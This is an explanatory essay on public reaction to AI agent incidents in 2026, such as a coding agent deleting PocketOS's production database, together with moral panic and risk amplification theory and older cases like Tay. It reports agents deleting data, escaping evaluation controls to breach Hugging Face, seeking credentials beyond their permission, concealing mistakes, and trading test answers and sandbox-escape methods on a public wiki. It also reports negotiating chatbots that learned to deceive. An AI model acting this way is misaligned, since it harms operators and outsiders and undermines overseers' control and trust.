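# How Public Reactions to AI Agent Incidents Shape Norms and Policy

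## What is an AI agent incident, and how does the public come to hear of one?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, often many in a row, without a person approving each one. An AI agent incident is an event in which such actions cause or nearly cause harm. The public usually learns of one from a social media post, a news story or a company notice, and much of the argument about blame happens before anyone outside the organization involved has examined the records.

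On 25 April 2026, Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote on X that a coding agent had deleted his company's live database in about nine seconds and disrupted the business for 30 hours. PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies. Four days later the post had more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Crane blamed failures at two of his suppliers. In a FreeBSD forum thread, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, one reader asked who gives an agent enough control to delete vital data and all the backups, and another found the story unlikely. The chief executive of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, spoke of a "rogue customer AI". Railway recovered the data, changed how deletion works on its platform and published its own account of the cause on 28 April.

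The case proceeded roughly from the event to a first public account, the spread of that account, competing frames, a response and an investigation. A frame is an account that selects what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. Other cases follow the same order, with steps missing or swapped. In this case, the response came before the published explanation, which came from a company with a stake in the answer.

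### Developers, operators, incidents and hazards

The developer is the company that built the AI model, and the operator is the person or organisation that set up and runs the agent. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic was the developer, because the agent ran on its model Claude Opus 4.6, and PocketOS was the operator. Neither label fits Railway or Cursor, the coding tool through which the model worked. It is easy to confuse who made what. Leib's report, for example, describes Cursor as Railway's editor, although the two are separate vendors. Sometimes one company is both developer and operator, as OpenAI is when it runs its own models in training or tests.

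For "incident" the most widely used definition comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. They list four kinds of harm:

- injury to people's health;
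- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A company's financial losses count as harm to property. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not, counts as a hazard.

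So the choice between "incident" and "hazard" depends on whether harm occurred, whatever the system did. The OECD also runs a monitor that automatically sorts AI news into these two categories. Its entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is labelled an incident because customers had already been harmed. An earlier entry, *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), is labelled a hazard because no harm had yet occurred.

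"Agent incident", as defined at the start, is broader than the OECD's term because it includes near misses. Near misses count because an agent that deletes a database has done the same thing whether or not there is a good backup, and people online react in both cases. The PocketOS deletion looked permanent for about a day before the data came back, but the outage still caused harm.

### Norms, platform rules and regulations

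A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave, whether written down or not. For example, many people expect a person to approve an agent's destructive actions before they run. Crane pointed out that Cursor's own best-practice advice recommends human approval for privileged operations. Nobody fines a company for ignoring this norm.

A platform rule is a written rule that a website, company or software project enforces on its own users or contributors, such as Railway's new deletion policy. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, that customers who deleted data through the company's web dashboard already had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Under the new policy, Railway waits 48 hours in both cases.

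The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) calls existing reporting duties narrow and fragmented. As of May 2026, it found only two other jurisdictions with AI-specific reporting laws, California and New York, and New York's law applies only from 2027. Neither state's law requires reports to be made public, so most of what people know about agent incidents comes from other sources.

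### Four routes to publicity

The public may hear of an incident from the victim's own post. When the victim also runs the agent, such posts tend to describe the damage first and the details of the set-up later. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, wrote in February 2026 that an agent built with the program OpenClaw had raced through deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of cases from the accountants' professional body, includes her later explanation that she had tested the agent on a dummy inbox, but the real one was too big and the agent lost the original instruction. She called it a "rookie mistake". Crane's first post was incomplete in a different way, because it reported the loss of three months of reservations before he could know that Railway still held backups.

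A victim with no connection to the agent knows even less. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. At the time of its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company was still working out whether the intruder had reached any partner or customer data. It also did not know which model had powered the agents, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. The answer came from OpenAI, which disclosed that its own models had escaped the intended controls during an evaluation.

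Developers' disclosures are more reliable about whose agents were involved, since a developer knows which agents are its own, but developers choose which incidents to disclose and may disclose them late. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which models had, among other things, concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use and uploaded files to the public internet. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the earliest to October 2025, about eleven months before the disclosure. At the same time, OpenAI said it would publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving third parties will take longer, and OpenAI may withhold details because of security or legal obligations. The public will therefore probably wait longest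 to hear about incidents that harmed outsiders.

The procedure is voluntary and can only cover what the company has noticed. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that the company rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them. Private warnings can also come well before public ones. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported that OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity by 26 September.

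Sometimes outsiders are the first to make an incident public. In late August 2026, independent researchers searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity found that thousands of agents had used DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board to trade test answers and ways around their restrictions. Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The researchers had to infer whose agents these were. About half of the agents had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, much of the traffic came from cloud servers that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly afterwards. This circumstantial evidence was fairly good, and OpenAI soon confirmed that the agents were its own.

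The researchers did not have access to the agents' reasoning. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) noted that they worked from the posts alone and made educated guesses about the rest. Reports also differed on the event's size and duration. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits, Ars Technica reported 18,000 messages over six weeks, and Fortune (2026) put the duration at roughly two months. Within days, volunteers were finding more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported likely agent activity on at least 14, including a high school chemistry wiki, but most finds were small and the volunteers had traced few of them to any company.

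The remaining route is a leak, or the release of internal documents. The Reuters story was partly a discovery and partly a leak. Two unnamed people said that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it quiet, and four said that attempts to widen the company's inquiry had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI said the claim that its lawyers had discouraged investigation was false. Readers had no document that could settle the matter. A similar dispute followed a Financial Times report in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had disrupted a cost exploration system of AWS, the company's cloud service, for 13 hours two months earlier. According to ICAEW, Amazon replied the next day that the cause was a misconfigured role, an error that any developer tool could have produced. Outsiders can learn from a leak what a company knew and when, but a leak is a much weaker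 guide to technical cause, because the people who talk may have seen only part of the evidence and the company gives its account as a rebuttal.

None of these routes yields a representative sample of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues warn that public databases built from news reports over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or diffuse harm. For example, an agent that quietly corrupts a few records a week produces no single dramatic event for anyone to post about.

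### Why the first account is incomplete

The evidence that would explain an incident mostly sits with the companies involved. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator needs:

- activity logs, meaning a record of everything that went into and came out of the system, including the instructions, the web pages or files the agent read, the model's reasoning text and its actions;
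- documentation of the system, including recent changes to it;
- information about the tools the agent could use and the access they gave it.

Users and bystanders seldom have all of this. Logs can contain personal data and system documents can contain trade secrets, so even a cooperative company may hesitate to publish them. Ezell and colleagues add that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find. The logs may also no longer exist. Under the terms Ezell and colleagues cited in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing.

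Crane did publish something that looked like inside evidence. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it listed the safety rules it had broken, and he called this a written confession. Unlike a log, which records events as they happen, the confession was generated afterwards in reply to his question. It may be accurate, but it needs checking against the record like any other explanation. Even reasoning text from the run itself is imperfect evidence because, as Ezell and colleagues note, it does not always reflect how the model arrived at its action.

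The operator's side can be missing for more ordinary reasons. Before the wiki story ran, OpenAI said it could not respond meaningfully to the report because Reuters and the researchers had declined to share it. An exclusive almost guarantees that the first account lacks a considered reply. In the PocketOS case, ABC News had asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but had no answer from either to print four days after Crane's post.

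Later investigations can fill some of these gaps. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the Hugging Face breach and could quote the agents' reasoning text, which Hugging Face did not have in July. But its inquiry concentrated on one week in July and left out OpenAI's internal investigation and planned fixes.

### Two questions about any change that follows

A rule that appears days after a public outcry may have been planned already. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that the wider platform improvements he was discussing with Crane were all in development before the deletion. The 48-hour delay for requests from programs is more likely to be an effect of the public reaction, because Railway introduced it that same week. But a private complaint from a customer with a missing database might have led to the same change, so the effect of the publicity is hard to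 separate from the effect of the incident itself.

The wiki report may also have influenced OpenAI's disclosure procedure. Gizmodo reported that within a day of the report, the company wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. OpenAI published the procedure 12 days after the report. But the Hugging Face breach had put the company under pressure since July, and it said it was already working with dozens of regulators. The existing rules had also left a gap. OpenAI had signed an EU code of practice with reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that the incident did not fit cleanly into either category.

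A change made after an incident may not address its root cause, an underlying condition without which the incident would not have happened. There may be several root causes. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as a chain that runs from the design of the system, through the circumstances in which it was working, to the error itself, so a fix can address one link and leave the others alone. The last visible step at PocketOS was a single delete request. By Abdelwahab's account, that request relied on an access token, a kind of digital key, which was stored on the user's machine and gave access to the whole Railway account when the task needed far less. The 48-hour delay makes the next such deletion reversible, but it does not stop an agent from picking up a similar token. On this point, Railway promised only to take another look at how customers choose their tokens.

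## How does alarm spread, and when is it a moral panic?

A moral panic occurs when people see a group or thing as a threat to society and their alarm is out of proportion to the measured harm. Anyone who uses the term is therefore making claims about both the reaction and the harm, and the reaction is usually easier to study. Hardly any of the millions of people who saw Crane's post about PocketOS could check what he wrote. They had to rely on his account, the news and what other people seemed to think. Alarm can spread that way whether or not it is justified.

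### The Mods and Rockers

The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the classic account of moral panic in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). He studied the British reaction to two youth groups of the early 1960s, the Mods, who rode scooters, and the Rockers, who rode motorcycles. Over the Easter weekend of 1964, bored young people in the seaside town of Clacton scuffled, threw stones, broke windows and wrecked some beach huts. Cohen put the damage at about £500. National newspapers wrote of a day of terror, as if gangs had invaded the town.

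Cohen found that reporters in this early coverage exaggerated the numbers and the violence, predicted that it would happen again, and turned ordinary things such as scooters and haircuts into symbols of trouble. The Mods and Rockers became "folk devils", people who stand for what is wrong with society. Simply Psychology's *Moral Panic* quotes Cohen's description of "editors, bishops, politicians and other right-thinking people" manning the moral barricades. The police then sent more officers to the resorts, magistrates handed out harsher sentences, and Parliament passed a Malicious Damage Act the same year. After a few seasons the public lost interest.

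The reaction also encouraged the behaviour. Police and reporters who expected trouble noticed small scuffles that nobody would have reported before, and young people went to the next resort because they had read that something would happen there. The criminologist Leslie Wilkins had described such a loop in 1964, in which punishing and shunning minor offenders drives them further from respectable society, so they offend more and are punished more.

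Only the reporting half of this loop applies easily to AI agents. After the German wiki story, the number of known cases rose because volunteers searched for more, and it would have risen even if agents' behavior had improved.

### Five criteria and three objections

Cohen described a sequence of events. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, contrasts this British version with an American one by the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, which fits the 1980s campaign over missing children. In 1994 Goode and Ben-Yehuda set out five criteria, which Garland, in *On the Concept of Moral Panic*, treats as the standard test:

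- concern: some conduct or event makes people markedly more anxious;
- hostility: they turn on the people they hold responsible, who become folk devils;
- consensus: there is wide agreement that the threat is real and serious;
- disproportionality: people exaggerate the extent of the conduct or the threat it poses;
- volatility: the alarm erupts suddenly and may die down just as fast.

Most of the argument has been about disproportionality, because judging it requires a measure of harm that doesn't come from the people who are alarmed. This was fairly simple at Clacton, where windows had already been broken and the cost could be added up, but the harm from a new drug is harder to measure. Goode, in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, defends the concept with the case of LSD in the 1960s. He argues that his critics wrongly expect a moral panic to look like people trapped in a burning building,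 when a new drug poses no such immediate threat. This is a fair reply to the objection that nobody was literally panicking, but it leaves open how much harm LSD was doing and who should have estimated it.

A second objection is that people can use the label to dismiss a real danger. Garland notes that it can be used to deflate someone else's claim without examining it. The Center for Data Innovation's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and Regulatory Caution* (2023) comes close to this. The think tank argued that fear of a new technology rises, peaks and declines as the public gets used to it, as happened with the printing press, the phonograph and early cinema. It concluded that policymakers should put rules aimed directly at generative AI "temporarily on hold".

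The argument relies on a list of fears that faded, which can't show that fears in general fade for lack of substance. Fear of leaded petrol, for example, was justified, because the fuel was highly toxic and governments banned it. The argument also assumes that the technology stays the same while the public adjusts to it. Generative AI in early 2023 mostly produced text and images for a person to look at, and people who got used to that learned little about software that can delete a database.

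In the third objection, from 1995, Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton argued that there were now so many media outlets, including small and specialist ones, that folk devils and their supporters could answer back, and a single hostile account was no longer sure to dominate. Cohen's Mods and Rockers had almost no way to reply to the newspapers. The accused in an agent incident are far better able to reply. Amazon answered the Kiro story within a day, and OpenAI employs people whose job is to respond. With this many voices, a society-wide consensus is less likely, although smaller panics can still happen within one online community.

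### How a risk grows or shrinks as news of it travels

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wrote *The Social Amplification of Risk* to explain why events that experts rated as minor sometimes caused huge reactions, while people largely ignored well-documented dangers such as indoor radon or driving without a seat belt. Their framework describes how a risk can come to seem larger (amplification) or smaller (attenuation).

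The process starts with an event, which gives off signals: a report, a rumour, a photograph. The signals pass through what Kasperson and colleagues call amplification stations, such as scientists, the bodies that manage the risk, news media, activist groups, public agencies and circles of friends. Each station changes the message before passing it on. They propose seven steps:

1. The station filters the signals, since nobody can take in all of them.
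2. It decodes what is left, working out what the message means.
3. It draws inferences, often with mental shortcuts.
4. It attaches values, which suggest what someone ought to do about the risk.
5. It checks this interpretation with peers.
6. It forms an intention, to tolerate the risk or to act against it.
7. It acts, alone or with others.

Four features of the information affect how large a risk seems as news of it spreads: how much information there is, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what its words and images call to mind. The PocketOS story was strong on all four. It drew millions of views, people openly disputed who was to blame, the deletion took nine seconds, and "confession" and "rogue" are words people normally use about criminals. A misconfigured access token was a large part of the cause, but it has none of these qualities.

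Alarm also depends on what an event seems to foretell, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause great alarm if people take it as a sign that experts are not in control. Their main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. They expected no deaths from the radiation it released, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and turned more of the public against nuclear power.

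Effects of this kind spread beyond those first affected. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of one contaminated cheese, worldwide sales of that cheese fell by over 25%, including for French producers who had at first been pleased. The response can also add to the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest phases of operation.

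This framework differs fundamentally from moral panic theory because Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts. In their view, a count of deaths and damage leaves out things people reasonably care about, such as fairness and whether the managers can be trusted, so a strong public reaction may correct the experts' assessment. The framework can therefore describe how alarm about AI agents grew, but it can't show that the alarm was excessive.

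Evidence for the framework is mixed. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a 2015 experiment by Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message on a controversial topic along a chain, and the perceived risk grew as the message travelled. HSE (2001), a research report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, found the framework useful for raising questions but concluded that it gave no coherent account of how the many different media work. The report also concluded that the public combine what they read with their own experience rather than passively receiving expert knowledge. That seems right for agent incidents too, since a programmer who has once deleted the wrong table will read Crane's post differently from someone who has never seen a database.

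### Cascades

The framework explains little about why so many people would settle on the same view. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) proposes a mechanism based on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 1996, about 500,000 cars hit deer in the United States and 100 people died, but Americans thought industrial waste dumps were much more dangerous because the media covered them so heavily. In an availability cascade, repeating a claim makes it easier to recall and therefore more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it.

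People join in for two reasons. The first is that they want the truth and take other people's beliefs as evidence, which can start an informational cascade. Kuran and Sunstein imagine that Ames signals that a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but believes it because Ames does. Cotton would have laughed at the idea but takes it seriously because two people already believe it. By the time Douglas and Entin hear the claim, they accept it without further thought.

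In a reputational cascade, people go along with the majority because they want approval. An official who privately thinks a chemical spill is harmless may express grave concern to avoid looking callous. Sceptics, unlike people who agree with the majority, also have to explain themselves at length, and some keep quiet just to be left alone. Kuran and Sunstein point to Solomon Asch's experiments, in which a third of the subjects gave plainly wrong answers about the length of a line after hearing everyone else do so, but hardly any did when even one other person disagreed with the group.

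Informational and reputational cascades look the same from outside. Good evidence should stop an informational cascade, but a reputational one can continue among people who have already seen the evidence. An anonymous survey can help tell them apart. If people say much the same in private as in public, fear of disapproval is probably not driving them.

The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published the standard model of an informational cascade in 1992. For a simple version, suppose an AI agent has deleted a database, and the cause is equally likely to be a fault in the AI model or a mistake by the operator. People post their verdicts one after another. Each person has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. They can also see the earlier verdicts, but not the clues behind them. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with their own clue.

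The first two people will then both follow their clues. Suppose both blame the model, and the third person's clue points to the operator. The chance of getting these three clues is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 if the model was at fault, and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 if the operator was. The probability that the model was at fault is therefore 0.147/(0.147 + 0.063), or 70%, so the third person rationally ignores their own clue and blames the model. The fourth person can work out that the third would have blamed the model whatever the clue, so the third verdict adds no information. That leaves the fourth person in the same position as the third, and they and everyone after them also blame the model, whatever their own clues.

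The first two clues are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. Otherwise they disagree, the two verdicts cancel out, and the next two people start over. Eventually a pair agrees and the crowd follows it, so the crowd settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%.

This error rate of about 16% is better than the 30% of one person alone, but it doesn't improve as the crowd grows. If five people voted on their own clues without seeing each other's votes, the majority would be wrong about as often. With 101 such people, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. So a thread in which thousands of people agree may be worth about five independent opinions.

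Such a consensus is also fragile. The crowd's belief rests on two clues, which give odds of about 5.4 to 1 in its favor. One contrary source that everyone knows to be right 90% of the time gives odds of 9 to 1 against it, which is enough to change the whole crowd's mind. A published log could have this effect if people trust it. But Kuran and Sunstein warn that people discount a source with a stake in the answer, and that reassuring data from the chemical industry might even make them suspect a cover-up. In most agent incidents, the logs belong to a company with such a stake.

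In real threads, readers often can't tell an independent verdict from a repost, so they may count the same clue many times and become more confident than the model predicts. Still, the crowd in the example is right 84% of the time, and a cascade is not evidence that the alarm is false. Kuran and Sunstein say that campaigns to start cascades often do good by overcoming public indifference to problems that have gone unmentioned for years.

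### How long attention lasts

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs divided public attention to a problem into five stages. First, only some experts or interest groups worry about the problem. Second, a dramatic event, which policy scholars would call a focusing event, causes both alarm and confidence that someone can fix the problem quickly. Third, people gradually learn that the fix would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Fourth, interest declines, partly because a newer problem arrives. Fifth, the issue gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes set up during the alarm mostly survive.

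Downs gave the order of the stages in his cycle but not how long each lasts. He thought the cycle was most likely when a minority suffers, a majority or a powerful minority benefits, and the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. Agent incidents seem to meet the first two conditions, since few people have lost data to an agent and a great many find agents useful. They don't yet meet the third, because they are still exciting. On Downs's account, interest should fall once a deleted database is no longer a novelty, whether or not anyone has fixed the cause.

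*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's cycle against 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade of change, and these peaks came when public concern was highest or just afterwards. In the areas compared, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, as Downs would expect.

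The 66% is weaker than it looks. One of the five areas behind it is education, which the study's figures show peaking in the 1970s, the last decade covered. The five leave out housing, which peaked in the 1940s and was no more active afterwards than before. The timing result matters more here. Governments that reorganise in response to alarm tend to do so early, when they may know least about the cause.

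Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, explains why knowledge about a new technology's effects comes late. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and she compared the children to alcoholics. Almost nobody worries about radio drama now, but researchers have since made similar claims about social media.

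Orben describes four stages of alarm about a new technology. First, society becomes worried about it. Second, politicians take up the worry and ask scientists to find answers. Third, the scientists start from scratch because they treat each technology as unlike any before it. Fourth, their results come too slowly to guide policy, and by then a newer technology has the public's attention. In *Harmful effects of digital tech*, an account of her later work from St John's College, Cambridge, she says that scientists lack the basic tools to produce good evidence quickly.

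Downs attributes the end of alarm to the cost of solving the problem, while Orben attributes it to the arrival of the next invention. Orben's cases mostly concern slow effects on children, such as aggression, which take years to study. The cause of a single agent incident can come out within days if the companies share their records, as Railway did in its account. Judging how dangerous agents are in general is more like studying Orben's cases, and because agents change faster than radio did, a careful study may describe models that nobody uses any more.

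### Is the alarm about AI agents in 2026 a moral panic?

*Concern* is the easiest of the five criteria to test. A survey that asks the same questions every few months can show whether more people are worried about agents than before. View counts are a poor substitute, because the millions who saw Crane's post included people who were amused or thought he had made it up. But by autumn OpenAI was dealing with dozens of regulators and promising faster disclosure, which it would probably not have done if nobody were worried. This criterion is probably met, at least among people who follow technology news.

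*Hostility* is present, but people direct it at different targets. In the PocketOS case, some blamed the suppliers, while others blamed the agent or the operator. Researchers could measure how blame is divided by sorting a large sample of posts by who is blamed. If most people blame the agent, it would be an unusual folk devil, because Cohen's were young people with little power, whom magistrates could punish and newspapers could shame. Shaming an agent achieves nothing, and the companies behind it are among the most powerful in the world.

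The same disagreements count against *consensus*. This criterion requires wide agreement that the threat is real and serious, which surveys can measure. People may agree on that while disagreeing about blame. The PocketOS discussion did not meet even this criterion, since some readers doubted that the event had happened as described. Security staff or open-source volunteers may well have a local consensus, as Kuran and Sunstein expect within subgroups.

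Counts of news stories and searches can test *volatility*, but the result would be hard to interpret. Stories about agents deleting things or breaking into places came in February, April, July, September and October 2026, so a graph of attention would probably show a series of spikes. Either a panic that keeps restarting or a real problem that keeps producing incidents could cause that pattern. Telling them apart would require the rate of incidents per agent in use, and the public knows neither the number of incidents nor the number of agents.

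*Disproportionality* suffers from the same gap, and from a worse one. The harm in the cases described so far is mostly outages, intrusions and lost data, some of which the owners recovered. If people feared only that, researchers could compare the harm with the alarm, as Cohen did with the cost of the damage at Clacton. But much of the alarm is about what more capable agents might do later, and the record contains very little evidence about rare disasters. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.01%. Three years without a catastrophe would have a 97% chance if the first is right and a 99.97% chance if the second is. Three such years therefore barely favour either view, although the first person has reason to be a hundred times more alarmed. They are even weaker evidence about future risk if agents are becoming more capable, because the agents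 in those years were less capable.

People can learn about large incidents from small ones. In the Hugging Face breach, the damage mattered less than the discovery that OpenAI's controls had failed. Kasperson and colleagues call this signal value, and it is a legitimate reason for alarm to exceed the harm done. But this reasoning is easy to abuse, because almost any mishap can be presented as a warning of something worse.

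Parts of the question can be tested now. Goode and Ben-Yehuda suggested looking for inflated or invented figures, for equally harmful things that get less attention, and for attention that rises when harm does not. Crane's first account overstated his losses, though he seems to have believed it. A better test would compare the coverage of outages caused by agents with that of equally long and costly outages caused by people. Without such a comparison, nobody has shown that the alarm of 2026 as a whole is a moral panic. If the agent cases got far more coverage, the alarm would be out of proportion to present harm, but someone who sees each deletion as an early sign of worse harm could still defend it.

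## What happened after the best-known AI incidents before agents?

Older incidents are easier to judge than those of 2026 because most of the facts are now known. The six best-known cases from 2016 to 2023 involved chatbots, self-driving cars and a simulation that never took place. None involved an AI agent of the kind that deleted PocketOS's database. But in each case people based their opinions on a company statement, a news story or a screenshot, as they do now.

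### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within hours it was posting racist and political messages, at first repeating users' messages and later composing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The BBC's *Tay* called the chatbot a "holocaust-denying racist". Microsoft took it offline within a day.

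People immediately began arguing about who was to blame. A Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek that Thursday that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay. Critics asked why its makers had not anticipated this, according to an essay from Santa Clara University. Others compared Tay with XiaoIce, another Microsoft chatbot, which about 40 million people in China were using happily. That comparison is weak evidence about who was to blame, because China censors online speech.

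On Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had tested Tay under many conditions but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He said Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, and it posted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

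Few further details emerged. Lee did not describe the vulnerability, but news reports traced some of the worst messages to a feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed. The only evidence that the attack was coordinated is Microsoft's own statement. Even if it was, that doesn't excuse the company, because the attack needed a weakness to exploit, and Lee accepted full responsibility for missing it.

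### Facebook's negotiating chatbots, summer 2017

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook published *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a paper on an experiment in which two chatbots negotiated in English over how to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each chatbot valued the items differently and could not see the other's values, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained the chatbots on 5,808 negotiations between people, then had them practise negotiating for points.

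The chatbots' points depended only on the deal, so they earned none for good English. When both chatbots kept learning from each other, their messages drifted away from human language. Lewis and colleagues therefore stopped updating one chatbot and had the other practice with it, adding one update from the human dialogues after every four from practice. Facebook described the problem and the fix in its post of 14 June. An early report, The Next Web's *Facebook’s AI accidentally created its own language* (2017), called the new language mostly gibberish.

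The alarm came six weeks later. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, traced how the story changed on the way:

1. On 14 July the website Co.Design asked whether researchers should stop AI from inventing languages. It printed a garbled exchange between two chatbots, "Bob" and "Alice", but correctly reported that Facebook had made its chatbots go back to English.
2. On 29 July the website Inquisitr reused the exchange and compared the case to the *Terminator* films.
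3. On 30 July Tech Times published a story that linked to Inquisitr's.
4. The Indian news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets took the story from IANS. The agency also placed the experiment just after a public quarrel between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg in late July, although Facebook had published it more than a month before.

As the story spread, reports began to describe a change to Facebook's chatbot experiment as an emergency shutdown. According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), the Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and Australia's Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency".

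On 31 July Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and explained that changing an experiment's parameters is different from shutting down an AI. McKay (2017) corrected the story for Gizmodo the same day in *Negotiating chatbots fool users, invent language, raise fears of AI*. Several national newspapers in Britain still ran the scare story on 1 August, according to The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017), and the BBC then debunked it again. The first corrections reached technology readers quickly but didn't stop those newspapers, though nobody seems to have counted how many people read each version.

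No rule or product change followed, because the chatbots were not a product and the researchers had fixed the language before anyone was alarmed. The facts had been public since June. A Facebook spokesperson later told eWeek that the invented language wasn't what the team had set out to study (*Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*).

One result in the original paper might have justified some concern. The chatbots sometimes feigned interest in a worthless item so they could later "compromise" by giving it up, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the chatbots had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. None of the headlines BOOM collected mentions this.

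### The Uber test car in Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

Public attention went to the driver and the car. Tempe police determined that Vasquez had been watching the TV show *The Voice*, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. When federal investigators released early findings, KQED's headline in *Safety Agency* was that the car had detected Herzberg but hadn't slowed. When the investigators published over 400 pages of documents in November 2019, Fortune (2019) led with the news that nobody had programmed the car to recognise jaywalkers.

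Uber stopped its road tests immediately after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state eight days after the crash. When Uber resumed testing elsewhere, it put a second employee in each car, monitored the employees' attention in real time and kept the carmaker's emergency braking switched on. The central reservation where Herzberg had crossed had a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway, and Tempe replaced the path with rocks.

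The investigator was the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its final report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), came out 20 months after the crash. The board determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also named contributing factors:

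- Uber assessed safety risks inadequately, oversaw its drivers ineffectively and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The board attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.
- Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
- Arizona's Department of Transportation did not oversee the testing of automated vehicles sufficiently.

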